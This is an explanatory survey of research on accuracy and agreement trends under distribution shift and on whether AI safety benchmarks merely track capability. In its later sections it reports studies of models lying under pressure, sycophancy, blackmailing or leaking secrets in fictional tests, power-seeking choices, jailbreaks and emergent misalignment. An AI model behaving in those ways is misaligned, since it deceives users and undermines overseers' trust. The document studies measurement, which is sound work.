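Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark can measure reliance on misleading cues only if its shift makes those cues harmful. Under the conditions they derive for such a test, models should not fall on a strong positive line, yet they do on most of the popular benchmarks the paper audited. If they are right, ordinary training often wins on DomainBed and WILDS because the shortcuts that specialised losses are meant to remove seldom hurt accuracy on those datasets.

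Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the risk with a 2019 study of chest X-rays. A model that learned to detect collapsed lungs had picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. This cue would also raise the model's score on a test set from another hospital with the same practice, but the model would still miss untreated patients. WILDS supports the argument, since the dataset on which group DRO clearly beat ordinary training was CivilComments, where the test measures performance on the worst demographic group.

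A dataset without a line is not necessarily a good test. Camelyon17 may lack a line partly because its slides contain few independent examples, and the WILDS comparison of losses on it was too noisy to rank the losses. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which cues go with which labels. A clean line can still help with choosing a model. If the shift in deployment resembles the one in the benchmark, the line is evidence that any shortcuts the models take do little damage there, and that a more accurate model is the better choice.

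A second paper from an overlapping team goes further and looks for reversals inside the benchmarks that have a line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per task and recorded which OOD examples each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest possible correlation. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

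| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset with a falling trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
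| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A search for images that break a trend will find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation on others. The result held when the two groups came from different architecture families, though the correlations changed in strength. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled images don't explain the result. Mania and Sra's argument gives another reason to take the subsets seriously. If dominance were perfect on the OOD data, a stronger model would get right everything that a weaker one did, and no subset could show a falling trend. A falling trend that holds on new models therefore means that stronger models regularly fail on images that weaker ones get right.

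The correlations don't measure how much OOD accuracy changes as ID accuracy rises. On the chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 on the selected 77 percent. For OOD accuracy to rise overall while falling on the selected images, it must rise more than three times as steeply on the rest. The decline on the selected images is therefore probably shallow. The subsets are also hard to interpret, because language and vision models gave inconsistent descriptions of what set the selected images apart.

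Vision-language models that classified the images without fine-tuning showed no reversal. Their accuracy on the ID data correlated with their accuracy on the selected subsets, with coefficients between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, because these models had not trained specifically on either set, or may have seen both.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a cue can be misleading even if it helps on the whole OOD set, because average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls for particular groups. They associate the opposing view, that such a cue is not misleading, with Wenzel and colleagues. Only the chest X-ray dataset had the records they needed to identify the affected groups. On that dataset, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on patients with an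 enlarged cardiomediastinum, the region around the heart.

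## Can the trend predict accuracy on unlabelled data?

The accuracy trend predicts OOD accuracy only after someone has labelled shifted images and fitted the line to them. Anyone with enough labels to do that could measure a model's OOD accuracy directly. A hospital that wants to use a tumour detector on its own slides usually has many slides but few labels, so the trend alone doesn't help it. On many shifts, however, researchers can recover the line without labels, from how often neural networks agree with each other. The resulting estimates are usually within about two points of the true OOD accuracy, which is close enough to warn of a large drop but too coarse to show whether a robustness intervention beats the trend by a point or two.

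### Agreement in place of accuracy

Agreement is the share of images on which two models give the same prediction, whether right or wrong. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured it for pairs of networks on more than 20 shifts, mostly with the models that Miller and colleagues had trained. They plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement on probit axes and compared the result with the accuracy line for the same networks:

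| Shifted test set | Accuracy: slope | Intercept | r² | Agreement: slope | Intercept | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (repeat collection) | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another repeat collection) | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 |
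| FMoW satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam camera traps | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |

Wherever accuracy followed a linear trend, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Where accuracy was scattered, agreement was also scattered. To test whether the slopes matched, the team compared them in 1,000 random groups of ten models per dataset. The difference was too large to attribute to chance only on CIFAR-10.2.

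There is no obvious reason the two lines must match. Accuracy is a model's agreement with a perfect classifier, but two imperfect networks can also agree on a wrong label, and how often they do so could change after a shift.

### From agreement to an estimate

The simpler of the two methods that Baek and colleagues propose is ALine-S:

1. Measure each model's ID accuracy on labelled validation images.
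2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on those images and on the unlabelled OOD images.
3. Convert the agreements to probits and fit Φ⁻¹(Agr₂) = a · Φ⁻¹(Agr₁) + b, where Agr₁ is ID agreement and Agr₂ is OOD agreement. If the points don't lie close to a line, stop.
4. Put each model's ID accuracy into the same line to estimate its OOD accuracy.

If the fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3, a model with 85 percent ID accuracy has an estimated OOD accuracy of 73.7 percent. The probit of 0.85 is 1.036, the line maps this to 0.9 × 1.036 − 0.3 = 0.633, and the normal CDF of 0.633 is 0.737.

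ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two models with the same ID accuracy, so it assumes that every model's effective robustness ρ is zero. ALine-D drops that assumption by using each model's own agreements. If accuracy and agreement share a line, subtracting one equation from the other removes the intercept and leaves, for each pair of models h and h′,

½ [Φ⁻¹(acc₂(h)) + Φ⁻¹(acc₂(h′))] = Φ⁻¹(Agr₂) + a · { ½ [Φ⁻¹(acc₁(h)) + Φ⁻¹(acc₁(h′))] − Φ⁻¹(Agr₁) }

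The right-hand side can be computed without OOD labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, and each model adds one unknown, its OOD accuracy, so three models are just enough to solve for the accuracies. Fifty models give 1,225 equations, and ALine-D finds the accuracies that fit them best.

Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, each have 85 percent ID accuracy, and each pair agrees on 85 percent of ID images. The slope is still 0.9. On the shifted images, B and C agree 73.7 percent of the time, as the line predicts, but A agrees with each of them only 70 percent of the time. ALine-D then estimates that accuracy on the shifted images is 73.7 percent for B and C and 66 percent for A.

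ALine-D therefore treats unusual disagreement as a sign of error, which could mislead anyone looking for robust models. If model A disagreed with the others because it was right on images they got wrong, its true OOD accuracy would be higher than theirs, but its estimate would still be lower.

### How large the errors are

Most rival methods use a network's confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) picks the threshold at which the share of ID images above it equals the ID accuracy, then takes the share of OOD images above the same threshold as its estimate. Difference of confidence (DoC) starts from ID accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence. Another simple method takes the OOD agreement itself as the estimate. Baek and colleagues report these average errors, in percentage points:

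| Shifted test set | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DoC | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 8.69 |
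| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |

ATC predicts accuracy nearly as well as ALine-D on most shifts that have a linear trend, and clearly better on ImageNetV2. ATC does worse on inaccurate models than on accurate ones, while ALine-D works about as well on both. Baek and colleagues ran the confidence methods with and without rescaling the network's confidence and reported the better result. Choosing the better result requires OOD labels, so the comparison slightly favours the confidence methods.

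The 3.93 on CIFAR-10.2 shows that a close linear fit for agreement does not guarantee a good estimate of accuracy. The agreement line there fits almost perfectly, with an r² of 0.996, but its slope is too steep. For a network with 95 percent ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6 percent, while the accuracy line predicts 83.6 percent.

On ImageNetV2 the mismatch is smaller, but still large compared with the effects robustness researchers look for. The agreement line predicts 68.7 percent accuracy for ResNet-152, whose true accuracy is 67.0 percent. Using that line in place of the trend would put the network's ρ at −1.7, when it is close to zero. Few interventions in the 2020 testbed moved a model that far from the trend.

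On iWildCam and Camelyon17, where there is no linear trend, ALine-D was off by about 5 points. Most other methods did worse, though a network's average confidence was slightly more accurate on iWildCam, with an error of 4.46. ALine's advantage on such data is that users can see from the scatter in agreement that they shouldn't trust the estimate, which they can't tell from a confidence score.

Using few models hurts the estimates less than one might expect. According to the appendix of *Agreement-on-the-Line*, the error in estimated accuracy on ImageNetV2 was about 2.5 points with a handful of models, and the error on fog stayed below 1.8 points for every number of models. On CIFAR-10.1, the error fell quickly as the number of models grew. Someone with only one model can compare copies saved during training, which gave errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2. Mixing architectures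 helped on CIFAR-10.1 and fog, but on the satellite images ten networks of one architecture gave better estimates than ten of different architectures.

The method does not work for every kind of classifier. Random forests and other older classifiers fall on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but on foggy CIFAR-10 images their agreement follows a different line. Estimating the accuracy line from their agreement would therefore give the wrong slope and intercept.

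### Why the two lines match

Researchers already knew that two training runs of one architecture agree on ID images about as often as each is correct, provided their combined confidence is well calibrated. This cannot explain what Baek and colleagues found, because their linear trend also holds for pairs of models with different architectures, whose agreement differs from their accuracy.

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) proves results for a simpler case, a two-layer network that keeps its random first layer and trains only the second to predict a number. The paper measures disagreement as the squared difference between two models' predictions, and lets the numbers of examples, inputs and features grow together. When the network has more features than training examples and no penalty on its weights, disagreement and error follow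 lines with the same slope, but the intercepts can differ. This linear relationship does not hold when there are fewer features than examples, or when the two models share the same random first layer and differ only in their training data.

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, returned to classification and used the two-class Gaussian model that Miller and colleagues had used for accuracy. They represent a partly trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible weights w* and a random direction ε at right angles to them:

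w = c · w* + √(1 − c²) · ε

A classifier with c = 0 performs at chance, and one with c = 1 is the best possible. How often two such classifiers agree depends on their accuracies and on their similarity s, the cosine of the angle between their weights. If the shift only rescales the data, multiplying the probit of every accuracy by a slope m, then accuracy falls exactly on a line for any set of linear classifiers, but agreement does so only if the classifiers are different enough.

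Two classifiers that both guess agree on a share ½ + arcsin(s)/π of images, both before and after the shift. If s is 0.5, they agree on two thirds of the images each time, but a line with slope 0.8 would require agreement to fall to 63.5 percent after the shift. If s is zero, they agree on half of the images each time, which does fit the line.

In high dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so the similarity of two trained classifiers is close to the product of their c values. With 500 dimensions, it is within 0.12 of that product in at least 95 percent of cases. With ten dimensions, the same bound is 0.9, which rules out almost nothing. The similarity must also be the right size, which depends on the accuracy of the best classifier. The average similarity matches the theory's approximate target when the best classifier has an ID accuracy of 98.6 percent for a slope of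 0.8, or 99.7 percent for a slope of 0.4. Larger shifts also leave less room for deviation. The theory therefore predicts that agreement will be least reliable under severe shifts, on hard tasks, and where the data vary mainly in a few directions.

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter tested this on linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features, using 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10. On six of them, accuracy followed a line more closely than agreement did. The worst was Gaussian noise, with an r² of 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. The variance of the features was concentrated in fewer directions for those six corruptions, as the theory predicts. A user relying on agreement would have wrongly concluded that the accuracy trend was weak, a fairly harmless mistake.

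The dangerous mistake is to infer a trend in accuracy when agreement follows a line but accuracy does not. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter argue that this should not happen in their setting, because one part of the deviation in agreement grows with the largest deviation in accuracy. If the slope is 0.8, the best classifier has 97.7 percent ID accuracy, and a classifier with 69 percent falls below the accuracy line, that part is at least 88 percent as large as the deviation in accuracy. But the bound covers only one of the three parts of the deviation in agreement, and the other two could offset it.

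Lee and colleagues found that on Camelyon17 and on a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller set of ImageNet pictures, disagreement followed a line while error showed no clear trend. Their explanation is that disagreement does not reflect changes in the relation between images and labels. If two hospitals drew the border between healthy and cancerous tissue differently, the same unlabelled slides would produce the same estimate for both, which could not be right for both. No method that uses only images can avoid this, so the check in ALine is useful evidence, but not proof, that the accuracy trend holds.

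### Pretrained models

Many classifiers start from one large pretrained model and train only briefly on the new task, so they may resemble each other too much for the method to work. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested this on CLIP by freezing its features and training many final classifiers on top. They varied the random starting weights, the order of the training data, or which 10 percent of the data they used.

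Only random starting weights made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two sources of variation, the classifiers agreed almost as often on shifted images as on familiar ones, so the estimates of OOD accuracy were too high. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error averaged 15 percent of the true accuracy with random starting weights and 36 to 37 percent with the others. This fits Lee and colleagues' result that models with the same random weights and different data do not form a line. It also qualifies the 2022 finding, based on models trained on raw pixels, that linear models do not show the effect.

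Saxena and colleagues then compared the methods on collections built with random starting weights. Errors are again percentages of the true score, not points:

| Shifted test set | ALine-S | ATC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.99 | 2.60 | 5.36 |
| ImageNetV2 | 8.43 | 3.02 | 8.43 |
| FMoW | 7.29 | 12.17 | 8.76 |
| Office-Home, art | 13.94 | 38.52 | 44.40 |
| Reading comprehension, Reddit posts | 3.48 | 19.06 | 9.18 |
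| Sentence pairs from another source (SNLI) | 2.10 | 6.30 | 8.40 |

The comparison leaves out shifts on which agreement had an r² of 0.95 or less. This is fair because a user could apply the same filter without labels. ALine-S predicts accuracy much better than the other methods on art and on questions about Reddit posts. But on ImageNetV2, its error of 8.43 percent amounts to more than 5 percentage points for a model with 65 percent accuracy, and ATC does much better.

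For language tasks, the team could also mix 11 base models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, because they all fell on the same accuracy line after fine-tuning. Image models pretrained on different datasets often follow different lines, so mixing them is riskier. Without fine-tuning, agreement did not reliably predict the accuracy of pretrained models.

Recent language models may also be growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models' judgements of texts with those of human readers. Excess agreement between pairs of models rose from 0.056 for 2024 models to 0.178 for 2026 models. Agreement with readers rose by a similar factor, so the models did not simply share more mistakes. But a line fitted to older models might not fit newer ones.

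### Adapting the network to the new images

Some distribution shifts show no linear accuracy trend until the networks adapt to the new images. Test-time adaptation updates a network on unlabelled test images while it classifies them. One method recalculates the averages and variances used to normalise the network's internal values. Another, TENT, also adjusts the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident.

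In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied seven test-time adaptation methods to more than 40 architectures. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, TENT raised the r² of the accuracy line from 0.39 to 1.0, and the average error of the label-free accuracy estimate fell from 11.99 to 2.34 points. On Camelyon17, the r² rose from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement.

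The Gaussian model suggests a reason, because in that model a pure change of scale guarantees a line. Kim and colleagues compared the features of clean and noisy images just before the final layer. Adaptation with TENT raised the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy class averages from 0.69 to 0.99, and between the covariances from 0.75 to 0.97. The remaining difference was mostly a change of scale, and the slope they calculated from it, 0.753, was close to the 0.778 they measured.

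Researchers often tune adaptation settings, such as the learning rate, on labelled OOD images that a real user would not have. Networks adapted with different settings fell on the same line, so Kim and colleagues could choose settings by ID accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the chosen model scored less than one point below the best available. A clearer line does not mean that adaptation improved the model, since on ImageNetV2 the line persisted whether adaptation raised or lowered OOD accuracy.

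### Estimates from a single model

ALine needs at least three models, but a company may have only one. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores that need only one model's predictions. Confidence alone can mislead, because a network may confidently assign the same few labels to nearly every shifted image. The researchers therefore also considered dispersity, or how evenly the predictions spread over the classes.

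Their most reliable score was the nuclear norm, which combines both. It arranges the predicted probabilities in a matrix P with one row per image and one column per class, and adds up the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along independent directions:

score = ‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n)

Here n is the number of images, k is the number of classes and ‖P‖* is the sum of the singular values of P. With ten classes, a network that gives all its predictions 100% confidence and predicts each class equally often scores 1. One that labels every image a dog with 100% confidence scores 0.32, although its average confidence is the same. One that gives every class the same probability scores 0.1.

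Scores that combined confidence and dispersity generally tracked accuracy best across image datasets and architectures. ATC and DoC did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-C, but less well for some architectures on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and on a test with three-dimensional changes to ImageNet pictures.

The nuclear norm rises and falls with accuracy but does not estimate it directly, so converting it to a percentage requires some test sets with known accuracy. It also relies on the classes being roughly balanced. Deng and colleagues found that it still works under moderate imbalance but that combined scores can fail when the imbalance is severe. For example, even a perfect classifier would score low on images from a camera trap that photographs mostly empty grass.

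## What do these results mean for claims that a method makes AI safer?

Developers often report that a new training method raised a model's score on a safety test. If more capable models score higher on that test anyway, and the method also made the model more capable, the higher score is not evidence that the method improved safety itself. Effective robustness was an early way to control for this problem in image classifiers, by subtracting the gain that the accuracy trend predicts. CutMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by about 2.5 points, but the trend predicted a gain of nearly 3 points, so the improvement was no larger than expected from higher accuracy alone.

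### A capability score for language models

Language models have no single counterpart to ImageNet accuracy, so controlling for capability requires another measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built one from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense, then checked how closely scores on popular safety benchmarks track it. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

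They put the scores of 26 chat models in a matrix B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the set of weights, PC₁, for which the models' weighted totals differ most. The capability score of model i is its weighted total:

capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounts for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores. It ranges from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

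Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, then computed its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and the team counted anything below 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
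|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages, a task used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
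| GCG | Resisting attack text found by an automatic search | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study followed capability closely. Those that did not mostly tested how a model behaves, as MACHIAVELLI does, rather than whether it knows the relevant norms, as ETHICS does. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because plausible arguments had often been misleading. In adversarial robustness, for example, AdvGLUE alters ordinary language tasks with typos and rewordings meant to fool a model. Its correlation with capability was 0.66, close to the 0.62 for the unaltered tasks. Correlations were negative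 for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

The team found the same split in image classifiers, using ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. Scores on ImageNet-A had a correlation of 0.98 with ImageNet accuracy, while resistance to the PGD attack among adversarially trained networks had a correlation of −0.42.

The low correlations are less certain than the high ones. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95 percent interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, but the study's models are not independent, since eight are Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes. The study provides much stronger evidence that TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability than it does for any ranking of the bias tests.

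### Later studies of language models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) had already repeated the 2020 image comparison for text, testing more than 350 question-answering models on 16 datasets. The robustness interventions stayed on the accuracy trend. Models that answered without any fine-tuning were among the exceptions, as zero-shot CLIP was among image classifiers.

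Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether a language model that beats its trend on one shifted test set also does so on others. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they measured each checkpoint's accuracy on an in-distribution test set (which they call "in-domain") and seven OOD test sets. For each OOD set, they fitted a trend to the checkpoints of one model, rather than to many models, and measured each checkpoint's effective robustness as its residual from that trend. They then correlated the residuals between every pair of OOD sets. If some checkpoints generalised better overall, their residuals would be high on most sets.

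The correlations between test sets showed no consistent pattern. Two sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not strengthen with model size. Raw scores also varied widely by test set. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0 percent on the related MNLI dataset but 49.7 percent on PAWS, where guessing gives 50. Some of the inconsistency is probably noise, because the OPT models stayed within four points of guessing on three of the seven sets, which leaves little real variation to correlate. But the largest OLMo2 model scored well above chance on those three, and the OLMo2 correlations showed no clear pattern either. The study covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Within those limits, the result matches what happened with DeepAugment, whose gain on ImageNet-R did not extend to ImageNetV2.

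Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, found more consistency in a different skill, working out through conversation which task a vague user wants done. Across 14 recent models, capability explained 43 percent of the differences between models on professional tasks and 50 percent on command-line tasks, and a component unrelated to capability explained another 39 percent on each. After the team removed the effect of capability, the models still ranked similarly across the three kinds of task, with an agreement of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 before. On online shopping, all 14 models scored between 81 and 88 percent on the task itself, but their scores for identifying the right product ranged from 0.28 to 0.81.

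Whether more capable models are safer depends on the benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that stronger models were generally safer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks over 134 models and found that they measure three separate things, one of which is how readily a model refuses. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation and three explained 77 percent, so there is no reason to expect a single correlation between "safety" and capability.

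### What a correlation leaves open

A safety score that follows capability can still measure something useful. Someone who wants fewer false answers is better off with a model that scores higher on TruthfulQA, whatever produced the score, just as someone labelling new photographs is better off with a more accurate classifier. Ren and colleagues' conclusion is about where researchers should spend their effort. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), adamk, Ren and colleagues argue that researchers can leave problems that shrink as models grow to the people making models more capable. This assumes that the test captures the whole problem, which they acknowledge may not be true. A high correlation can also mean that a benchmark misses the cases where safety and capability would diverge.

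A high correlation across public models also doesn't show what a targeted method could do. ImageNet-A has a correlation of 0.98 with ImageNet accuracy, yet WiSE-FT raised a fine-tuned CLIP's score on it by 14.5 points while adding only 0.6 points of ImageNet accuracy. One such case barely changes a correlation computed over 63 models, but it is easy to see when models are compared at equal accuracy. Ren and colleagues recommend designing benchmarks that do not correlate with capability. That removes the temptation to present capability gains as safety progress, but a tight correlation makes the baseline more precise. On ImageNetV2, the line fits so closely that a consistent gain of one or two points is visible.

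There is less evidence on targeted methods for language models, but it supports the same conclusion. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressure a model to make a false statement, ask it about the same fact neutrally, and count a lie when the two answers conflict. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on the neutral questions and −0.60 with honesty. Yet adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two fixed Llama-2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that fine-tuning aimed at safety reduced vulnerability much more than general gains in capability would predict.

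The −0.60 needs some care because the benchmark does not count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Small models may therefore look more honest partly because fewer of their answers can count as lies.

Safety training can also make capability look like the cause of safety gains. A commenter on the post by adamk and colleagues pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so capability and safety scores would rise together even if capability had no effect on safety. The correlations do not establish a cause, as adamk agreed. The 2020 image testbed avoided this problem by fitting its line only to models without robustness interventions. Ren and colleagues used chat models, which had already been trained to behave as assistants, but their results for base models, which have not had that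 training, partly address the concern. The correlation for TruthfulQA was 0.70 for base models, lower than the 0.81 for chat models but still high.

Trend lines fitted to today's models may also fail for later ones. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they repeated more misconceptions, but still larger ones later did better. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drift in a test of whether models blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, more capable ones behaved worse (correlation −0.44). Adding 19 more models brought the correlation to −0.16, although the uncertainty is large enough that the relationship may not have changed. Trends in small samples are even less reliable. Two agent-safety benchmarks seemed to trade off across seven models (−0.64), but not across 18 (0.02).

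### Reporting the gain over a matched baseline

A practical check is to report both the raw gain and how far the method moves a model relative to others of equal capability. Suppose a new training stage raises a chat model's truthfulness score from 60 to 68 percent and its accuracy on a broad exam from 70 to 76 percent. Models trained without that stage average 61 percent on truthfulness when they score 70 on the exam, and 67 percent when they score 76. The model was one point below its peers and is now one point above them. Six of the eight points come from capability, so at most two can be credited to the method. If ordinary models scatter by two points around the average, a single result like this is weak evidence. The same two-point gain in ten different models would be much stronger evidence, as the small but repeated gain from AutoAugment was.

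Where possible, the comparison should use the same model with and without the method, trained on the same data for the same time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes a similar comparison for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. It flags any fine-tuned model that scores more than 5 points below its base model on capability tests. It also compares models trained under similar conditions on example answers with different content. Lost capability explained only a small part of the change in behaviour, so the content of the training data was the likelier cause.

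The check has to work in both directions, because less capable models score better on some safety tests. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe, so a method that only made an agent less competent would make the agent look safer. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.69 on its main metric, a higher score than five of the 21 models they tested. Adversarially trained classifiers had a milder form of this problem on ImageNetV2, where their small gains against the trend came with a large loss of accuracy. A claim that a method improves safety should therefore include capability scores from before and after the method was applied, and results on ordinary, harmless tasks.

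Researchers may not keep to such a rule. Ren and colleagues note that early work on image corruptions proposed metrics that control for capability, but later work drifted away from them. They also cite the bias benchmark BBQ, which includes unambiguous questions as a control. These questions mostly test reading ability, and scores on them have a 0.77 correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind has reported those scores as a safety result.

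They would prefer metrics with the control built in, and their example is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is roughly the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The averages are taken over levels of confidence, and a lower score is better. A model that is always 70 percent confident and right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. A model that is always 95 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is overconfident, but scores 0.0025 + 0.09, or about 0.09. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the square root of its first part had a correlation of 0.20.

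Comparing a model with a matched baseline can show that a method helped without showing that the resulting system is safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 may be judged worse than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help with weapon design and GPT-2 cannot. A training method could make a model much better than its peers at refusing such requests and still leave it more dangerous than a weaker model with no safeguards.
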